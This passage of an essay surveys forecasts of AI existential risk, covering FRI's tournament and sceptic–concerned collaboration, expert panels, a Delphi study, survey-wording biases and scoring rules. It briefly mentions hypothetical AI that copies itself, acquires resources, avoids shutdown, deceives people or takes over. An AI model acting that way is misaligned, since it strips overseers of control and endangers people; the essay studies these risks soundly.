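According to the same comments, about 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The experts who stayed to the end may therefore have been unusually interested in existential risk, and 30 experts are too few to represent AI research as a whole.

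Alexander points out that the two groups gave similar answers wherever they had a good record of past events to go on, as with global warming or declarations of health emergencies. They disagreed about things that had never happened. They were also about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that one group was simply bad at forecasting.

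### Pairing worried people with sceptics

To find the reasons for the gap, FRI ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must describe each other's position fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Because FRI chose the groups for their disagreement, the finding is what happened to the gap between them during the project, not its size.

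Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's view and looked for *cruxes*. In this project, a crux was an event that people could check by 2030 and would change their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the 33 most promising into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

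The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two ranges still did not overlap.

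The two groups also disagreed when the question didn't require extinction. FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### Two explanations that failed

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea, suspected by some readers of the tournament results, that superforecasters would worry more if they properly understood the case for AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that when the sceptics described the concerned group's case, they left out the important point it began with, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Nate Soares had made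 the same point in his review of Carlsmith's report. The sceptics may have understood the individual arguments for worry without seeing how the concerned group combined them.

Different expectations about what would happen before 2030 do not seem to be the main cause of the gap between the groups, because the researchers calculated that learning what happened would hardly narrow it. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

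The rules of probability help to explain why the number is so small. If two coherent people agree on how likely an event is, they cannot expect learning whether it happens to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a worried person puts existential catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, they will move to 45% and 4.2%, a gap of 40.8 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0.2%, a gap of 19.8 points. The expected gap is therefore 24 points (0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8), the same as it is now.

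An event can do better only if they disagree about its chances. Suppose the worried person gives a different warning sign a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%. The worried person's forecast will move to 35% if the sign appears and 10% if it doesn't, and the sceptic's will move to 5.5% or 0.5%. If the chance that the sign appears is 35%, midway between their two estimates, the expected gap between their forecasts is 16.5 points. A good crux therefore has to be something that both sides find important and predict differently. Such events are hard to find for the near future because, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, people with a crux strong enough to settle the matter would already disagree less.

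Evidence that would change one group's forecasts often mattered little to the other. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power. Theoretical arguments for risk rarely persuaded sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations would. For at least half of each group, the answer to some question would be 5–10% or more as informative as knowing whether AI would cause the catastrophe. For example, a question would be this informative to a sceptic who starts at 1% if it had a 20% chance of an answer that raised the estimate to 3.4% and an 80% chance of one that lowered it to 0.4%.

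### Disagreement about the longer term

Rosenberg and colleagues found substantial evidence that the groups expected different things in the longer run. Both groups thought powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100, with a median forecast of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to sooner become far better than people at everything, and to more often develop goals that could lead to extinction. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would still be to kill every human and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements are mostly about what follows deployment, so they bear more directly on the five outcomes than a dispute about when powerful AI will arrive.

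FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics therefore expected people to remain in charge for centuries after powerful AI arrived. Some of them argued that even an AI that could do most thinking tasks would lack the physical abilities to do great damage, or would still need humans for a wide range of other jobs.

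This difference in pace helps to explain why the groups' forecasts were closer for the next thousand years. Both groups divided their probabilities among five outcomes worded not to overlap. Three were extinction caused by AI deliberately, by accident or through human misuse. The other two were a 50% fall in population caused by misalignment, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misaligned, faulty or misused AI. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly.

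The longer horizon explains at most part of the convergence. If a sceptic spread 30% evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, almost 20 times the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave to existential catastrophe by then. Sceptics must have expected most of the bad outcomes to come later than an even spread implies, or to be milder than existential catastrophe, or both. Because FRI changed the horizon and the list of outcomes together, we can't tell from the medians which mattered more. A miserable population of eight billion would count towards the 30%, so forecasters could agree about severe harm and still disagree widely about extinction.

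The researchers also describe differences of outlook that go beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species after more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought such arguments were unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is probably no exception.

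Sceptics could give a low estimate and still be concerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the earlier tournament, FRI asked superforecasters and experts to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

### A panel that assumes slow or rapid progress

The tournament and the collaboration both took place before most of the progress that made AI a matter of daily news. FRI now questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated rounds through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe, defined as before by the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Respondents answered for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Under rapid progress, it can by then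 match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario comes close to assuming superhuman AI, which most published forecasts do not. But it does not specify whether the AI is misaligned, so the 10% must be adjusted to estimate what happens after a misaligned system is deployed. Suppose an expert thinks that people would deploy such a system in half of the rapid-progress worlds and sees no other way for AI to cause a catastrophe. An answer of 10% then implies a 20% chance of catastrophe in the worlds where people deploy one. The adjusted figure would be much lower for an expert who expects most of the danger to come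 from terrorists or armies using AI. The 10% also leaves out any takeover that kills no one, since that would not count as a catastrophe.

The five-fold difference between the scenarios also can't be attributed entirely to speed. A world in which AI advances very quickly may differ in other ways, such as having governments in an arms race, and respondents can reasonably take that into account. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity, the same question that divided Carlsmith's reviewers.

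These estimates are lower than those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave a catastrophe of this size a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. An expert on the newer panel should have an overall estimate between their answers for slow and rapid progress, unless a middling pace is more dangerous than either. The lower estimates would be odd if AI experts had become more worried as AI improved. But the comparison can't show that opinion has shifted, because the panels had different members, the tournament had only 30 AI experts, and many of its experts had links with effective altruism.

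FRI also asked about the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which the median expert put at 15% by 2100 under rapid progress. It then calculated what share of each respondent's total came from AI. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

Experts and superforecasters thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on this question, so their low estimates for extinction don't reflect a general reluctance to predict trouble. Respondents most often expected such an event to involve errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Most such events would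 do contained harm, and many would not involve misaligned AI.

Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event happens by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050. Multiplying the experts' medians gives unconditional probabilities of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Experts and superforecasters also forecast when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. They gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. However, a government's willingness to withdraw a system after release is more relevant to forecasting whether a shutdown would succeed.

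### The Delphi method and 24 risks

People in a debate may defer to a famous colleague or to the majority. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this by keeping participants anonymous as they revise their ratings over several rounds. Participants also see one another's reasons, which should clear up disagreements that come from a misread definition and make those that remain more likely to be real.

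Researchers from MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere ran three such rounds with 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They used 24 categories of risk from an earlier review, which had sorted most of 1,725 documented risks into them. For each category, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. The catastrophic level included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

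They did this for two scenarios. In the one where organisations and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the risks had an average probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10%. The highest in the published list of the five most severe was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. Competition between developers or states averaged 16.6%.

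If people also took pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10% in the experts' five-year forecasts: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competition fell to 10% or below, even though it had tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity under business as usual. All 24 risks remained above 5%.

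These percentages are hard to convert into a probability of any one outcome. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities covers misuse, misalignment and accidents together, so it isn't an estimate for misalignment alone. The categories also overlap. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, but it could be little more than 21.5% if the experts had the same few disasters in mind each time.

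The harms within the catastrophic level also differ in severity. The researchers concede that lasting authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

As a rough check, the medians from FRI's expert panel imply about a 16% chance that by 2031 AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. The Delphi figure may be higher partly because it includes intangible harms, which FRI left out, and partly because it is an average, which a few very worried experts can raise, rather than a median. The Delphi experts also considered 24 dangers one after another, each with a top level marked "catastrophic", and may have given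 that level more probability than they would have if they had considered all the dangers at once. Anyone who quotes the Delphi percentages as the chance of a disaster should first explain why FRI's panel gave a lower probability to a broader question about deaths.

### Whether deliberation makes estimates more accurate

No one can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, so these projects cannot show directly that discussion improved such forecasts. Greater agreement would not show it either, since a group can converge on a mistake. People can also change their minds during a debate for other reasons, as the concerned participants did in response to the news in spring 2023. A proper test would randomly assign some forecasters to discuss questions and others to work alone, then compare their accuracy on events that soon resolve. Even if discussion clearly improved accuracy in that test,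 it might not do so for unprecedented events many decades away.

Adversarial collaborations on subjects other than AI can also end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group explained that they had learned when each side's theory held, but that neither side had won. Scholars who run an experiment together have its results to discuss, while the participants in FRI's project had only forecasts of future evidence.

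Discussion has been more useful for showing where people disagree. The collaboration's eleven sceptics expected powerful AI this century as confidently as the worried group did, which largely rules out doubt about its arrival as the reason for their low extinction estimates. If a survey had collected only probabilities of extinction, readers could still have attributed the superforecasters' low estimates to such doubt. Written reasons also let readers judge an estimate. Alexander had put the chance of AI extinction at 33% and lowered it only to 20–25% in response to the tournament's results, partly because McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments had not impressed him.

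A median forecast produced after weeks of debate therefore deserves extra weight mainly when the reasons behind it are good, and little just because people debated it. Most of the crux questions from 2023 will resolve in 2030, when it will be clear whether the sceptics or the concerned group made better short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100.

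## Experiments on how the question changes the answer

FRI's 2022 tournament gave every forecaster the same questions in the same format, so it could not measure the effect of the format. FRI tested that separately on members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction changed by a factor of 750,000 when they had to answer in a different format. In the tournament, the experts' median was only six times the superforecasters'.

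### Percentages and "1 in X"

In the public survey, 912 college graduates answered some of the tournament's questions in percentages. Most were from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with FRI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning during one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated each risk by filling in X in "1-in-X chance". The table compares their medians with the tournament's.

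| Respondents | Format | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, follow-up | 1 in X, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Anyone who saw only the first three rows might conclude that the public had roughly the same beliefs as the experts.

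The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Respondents were also answering for the second time, which may have suggested to some that their first answer was wrong. Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the format would matter by itself, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another expected the examples to account for most of the effect, and proposed showing some people very rare events as percentages and others fairly common events as odds.

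Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described another test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents then gave the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as the rarest example they saw.

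The second set of answers may not be more trustworthy than the first, even though respondents had real probabilities to compare with their own. An answer of 1 in 15 million is very confident. A respondent who gives it, and who sees even a 1% chance of a global nuclear war by 2100, would have to put the chance that such a war kills everyone at no more than 1 in 150,000, and few people have grounds for that.

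Percentages have the opposite problem. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, so someone who thinks a risk is tiny but real may choose 1% or 2% without meaning "1 in 100" or "1 in 50". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and who, by his account, told a journalist that she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI. When asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%.

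Most respondents probably believed that extinction was very unlikely, but nothing more precise. If so, neither format produced answers closer to what they believed, and neither median is a useful estimate of the risk.

At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to change their answers less, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could still be large. If the format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their median for AI extinction would fall from 0.38% to 0.00038%.

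Researchers can find out which question formats work best by asking about rare events whose frequency they know. Karger tried this during the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer, which Karger put at roughly 1 in 50,000. By then, an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats were producing more accurate answers than others.

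Rodriguez could use the comparison because she knew something about both stings and lightning. No one has comparable knowledge of AI extinction. One bias may also remain whatever format the question takes. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once asked to think about the event. Any survey about extinction has to ask people to think about it.

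### Listing the ways an event can happen

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. According to the theory, people judge each description by its *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s stands for support. The combined support for the items in a list of ways A could happen is never less than the support for A alone, and is usually greater, because the list brings to mind possibilities that people had overlooked.

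In one experiment, students put the chance that a random death in the United States had a natural cause at 58% on average. Estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes added up to 73%, although these categories together make up the same event. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013) notes that the excess typically grows as the event is split into more specific categories.

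The same thing could happen in a survey about the five outcomes of deploying a misaligned superhuman AI. Suppose that one forecaster's support is 60 for "no serious harm" and 40 for "serious harm", so she gives harm a 40% chance. The survey then splits harm into contained harm, recoverable catastrophe, permanent disempowerment and extinction, for which her supports are 25, 15, 12 and 8, a total of 60. Her probability of harm rises to 60 / (60 + 60) = 50%, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

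A survey could instead split "no serious harm" into four outcomes: people switch the system off after an early warning, the developer withdraws it for commercial reasons, safeguards block everything it tries, or it never gets a chance to act. If the combined support for these four is 90, her figure for harm falls to 31%.

| How the survey lists the outcomes | Support for no harm | Support for harm | Judged chance of harm |
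|---|---|---|---|
| One option each | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Harm split into four | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| No harm split into four | 90 | 40 | 31% |
| Both split into four | 90 | 60 | 40% |

Splitting both sides returns her estimate to 40% only because support for each side grew in the same proportion, which a survey designer cannot count on. A survey that offered the five outcomes as options would match the second row, because successful shutdown is the only one of the five that avoids serious harm.

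Listing examples of an event can lower its estimated probability. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 experiment by Sloman and colleagues, who replaced "disease" as a cause of death with pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases. People then judged death from disease less likely, contrary to support theory. Perhaps the unlikely examples drew their attention away from more common diseases. A questionnaire that illustrated AI takeover with molecular machines might lower estimates in the same way, because respondents who found the example far-fetched could overlook more ordinary routes, such as gradual dependence on AI.

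People can also judge an event less likely after learning the probability of every route to it. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) re-examined experiments on this effect and found that much of it came from a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers. They suspected that these people had misunderstood the numbers. All these experiments concern alternative routes to an event, whereas the multiple stage fallacy concerns steps that must all happen.

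### The pull towards equal shares

A person with little idea how to divide 100% among several options may start by giving each the same share and then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this with questions about the weather. Some people estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, a wording that suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Others estimated the chance that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. The first wording produced higher estimates, although the event was the same.

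The number of options should therefore affect estimates of extinction. Someone might say 4% after careful thought, but actually give an answer a quarter of the way from 4% to an equal share among the options. If extinction is one of five options, the equal share is 20% and she answers 8%. If the question is whether extinction will happen, there are only two options, so the equal share is 50% and she answers 15.5%.

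This may help to explain why, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was 9% for the worst of five options but 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment when asked about on its own. Those means would result if 24% of respondents had no idea and split the probability equally among the possible answers (20% for each of five options, 50% for a single outcome), while the others averaged 5.5% on both questions. The calculation doesn't show that this happened, but it shows that a minority of such respondents would be enough to produce the gap, and they need not have affected the medians.

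### Anchors and round numbers

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to a number they have just seen. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

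The number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, and a number from an expert is much harder to ignore. When the BBC suggested a 10% chance of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton accepted it as reasonable, and he might have said the same of 5% or 20%.

Respondents also round their probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) measured how rounding affects accuracy, using nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that the US intelligence community funded. Rounding the forecasts to coarse categories, such as those that match "unlikely" or "very likely", consistently made them less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information.

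Those questions resolved within a few years, and it is unclear whether anyone can forecast extinction as precisely. But rounding can change a small probability by a large factor. A forecaster who believes 0.2% and writes 1% has multiplied her estimate by five. If she writes 0%, she has called the event impossible, as several superforecasters did in answer to FRI's extinction questions. A forecaster may also write 50% to mean "I don't know", as Geoffrey Irving largely did.

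### Conditions that the respondent finds implausible

A sceptic who is asked what would follow the deployment of a misaligned superhuman AI has to assume a deployment she doesn't expect. Without noticing, she may instead give the probability that such a system is deployed *and* causes extinction.

The clearest evidence for this mistake comes from experiments with cards. In 2003 Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over told people how many cards of each kind were in a pack, then asked how likely statements such as "if the card is yellow, it has a circle on it" were. About half the participants answered with the conditional probability, the share of yellow cards that have circles. Most of the others gave yellow cards with circles as a share of the whole pack. In a pack with one yellow circle, four yellow diamonds and 32 red cards, the first method gives 20% and the second gives 2.7%.

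If forecasters make the same mistake, it will distort sceptics' answers most. Suppose two people both see a 20% chance of extinction if a misaligned superhuman AI is deployed, but one thinks deployment is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 1% likely. If both instead give the probability that deployment and extinction both happen, the first says 16% and the second says 0.2%. They would appear to disagree by a factor of 80 about what such a system would do, even though they agree.

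These participants knew what was in the pack and were judging statements, not forecasting, so we can't infer from the experiment how often AI forecasters make this mistake. The opposite mistake is also possible. AI Impacts asked a version of its question about human inability to control AI that some respondents may have read as conditional.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised its case for about 13 minutes, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event, and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

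The surveys used AI Impacts' general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with an added instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

Their median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Using the middle of each band, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only 35 people changed their answer, 29 upwards and 6 downwards, so the jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the topic:

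| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two people in the last row changed their minds, too few to show that experts found the case unconvincing. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed what people meant by "a little".

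The bands could have affected the answers. Any probability from 1 in 30 million to 4.9% falls in the lowest band, which the researchers counted as 2.5%, and people who picked bands at random would average 50%. The audience's mean before the talk was almost exactly 50%, but this is probably a coincidence, because these people had chosen to come and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

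The experiment had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Some may have reconsidered because they were answering again. Others may have taken the instruction to assume unimpeded development more seriously after a talk on why someone should impede it. Their answers could then have risen without any change in how dangerous they thought AI was overall.

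Mean confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that respondents genuinely changed their beliefs. But a persuasive talk would have this effect whether or not its conclusion was true. A better test would be to randomly assign volunteers to a talk by Soares, a talk by an equally capable sceptic, or a lecture on something else, and survey them again a month later.

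### Wording a question about the five outcomes

Researchers can easily avoid some of these problems. They can let people type any probability, however small, and show it back as both a percentage and odds before asking them to confirm it. If researchers provide comparison events, they should include both common and rare ones, and give different respondents different lists so that they can measure the effect of the examples. Respondents should see other people's estimates only after giving their own.

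The answer options are harder to get right. One solution is to split "no serious harm" as finely as harm. Another is to ask first whether serious harm would follow deployment, and then how likely each kind would be if it did. Yes-or-no questions bias answers too, towards 50%, so it is safest to assign respondents at random to one of these two versions and report the results separately. If the total probability of harm is 35% in one version and 55% in the other, readers should see both figures before any average.

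To check that respondents have taken the condition into account, a survey can ask how likely deployment is, then how likely extinction would be if it happened, and show them the overall probability their answers imply. Suppose a sceptic gives deployment a 1% chance and believes extinction would then be 20% likely, but writes 0.2%, the product of the two. She would see an overall figure of 0.002% and could correct her answer.

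Questions about extinction should also cover slightly smaller disasters. One commenter on Morris's post pointed out that about 99.99994% of people would have to die for the world's population to fall below 5,000, and guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%. A 99% loss would leave about 80 million people alive. If a forecaster gives a 99% loss almost the same probability as extinction, it is worth asking what she thinks would happen to the 80 million.

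## Rewarding honest forecasts of events that cannot be scored

A well-worded question helps people state what they believe, but it gives them no reason to think hard or answer honestly. In ordinary forecasting, organisers supply that reason by paying people according to a proper scoring rule. When the event is human extinction, the same payments reward forecasters for answering zero, because they can collect only if it doesn't happen.

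### Why the best answer becomes zero

Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability p and states q. Under the logarithmic score, she expects to get

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

As q rises, this changes at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it. She therefore does best by stating q = p.

After extinction, though, nobody can pay or penalise her. The first term disappears, leaving (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which falls as q rises, so her best answer is q = 0 whatever she believes. If she believes 10% and says so, her expected score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 = −0.095. Saying 1% raises it to −0.009, and saying 0% raises it to zero. The logarithmic rule normally deters an answer of 0% with an infinitely bad score if the event happens, but nobody would be left to impose it. The Brier score fails in the same way, because the remaining expected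 penalty is (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0.

Milder outcomes distort the answer less. Let w be the value of a dollar to her if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. She maximises wp ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), so she should state q = wp/(wp + 1 − p). If she gives permanent disempowerment a 20% chance and expects money to be worth half as much afterwards, she should state 11%. After a recoverable catastrophe, a survivor might need money more. If she gives that event a 20% chance too and expects money to be worth twice as much, she should state 33%. Paying for forecasts of the five outcomes could therefore push some estimates down and others up.

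These calculations assume that the forecaster cares only about the payment. Many forecasters also want to be right, and a small prize may not change what they write. But few of today's adults will be alive in 2100 to collect a prize, so even one that didn't distort their answers would give them little reason to work hard.

### Markets, loans and interest rates

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A contract that pays after extinction is worthless to its holder, so nobody would buy it to make money. The opposite contract, which pays if humanity survives to 2100, doesn't reveal the risk either. Extinction would make other savings worthless too, so fearing it gives people no reason to prefer other ways of saving until 2100. The contract's price would mostly reflect interest rates.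 At a real interest rate of 3% a year, $1 in 2100 is worth about 11 cents today even if survival is certain.

People who fear extinction have more reason to prefer money now to money later, so a loan can serve as a bet on it. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, he gained from the deal only if he put the risk above 50%. If he discounted the future by 3% a year, anything above 27% was enough.

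The terms of such a loan therefore reflect both fear and impatience, and an observer can't separate them. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay, which keeps the sums small. And someone who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no reason to accept a sceptic's terms, however worried she is.

Real interest rates let us apply this reasoning to the whole economy. If savers thought the world might soon end, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In a standard model of saving, the real rate is r = ρ + h + γg, where ρ is impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years would add about one percentage point to r. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this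 kind of argument in 2023 to infer that markets expected neither disaster nor an enormous boom from AI in the next few decades.

Bond prices respond to expectations before anything happens, so investors don't have to wait until after extinction to collect. But interest rates rise both when people fear that AI will kill them and when they expect it to bring rapid growth, so a one-point rise could reflect either. An investor who sees a danger that others miss also has limited power to correct the price, because she makes a trading profit only if other investors come to agree with her before the disaster. If they don't, she can only borrow and spend the money before it happens.

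### Predicting another group's answer

Organisers can score forecasts against other forecasts instead of waiting for the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting people with good forecasting records, dividing them into two separate teams, and asking each person to predict the other team's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If someone predicts 4% and the other team's median is 3%, the organisers can score the one-point error the same day. The argument for this method, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains it, is that people who expect everyone else to aim for accuracy will converge on the most accurate answer.

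Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three give the same answer, so they can win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and believe that everyone who does it will reach the same number, then only 500 million can win.

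Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median rewards them for reporting their own beliefs only if they expect that group to agree with them. For AI extinction, that expectation would be mistaken. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts argued for months, and their final medians still differed by a factor of eight. An expert who believes the probability is 20% but has to predict the superforecasters' median would score best by answering about 0.4%.

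A model in the same paper lets us calculate how far the prize would pull her from her own view. It assumes that a forecaster wants to be close to both the truth, with weight α, and the others' average, with weight π. Her best answer is the weighted average of her own estimate and the average she expects from the others. If she believes 10%, expects the others to average 2%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she should state (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4%. She states her real belief only when she has no reason to expect the others' average to differ from it.

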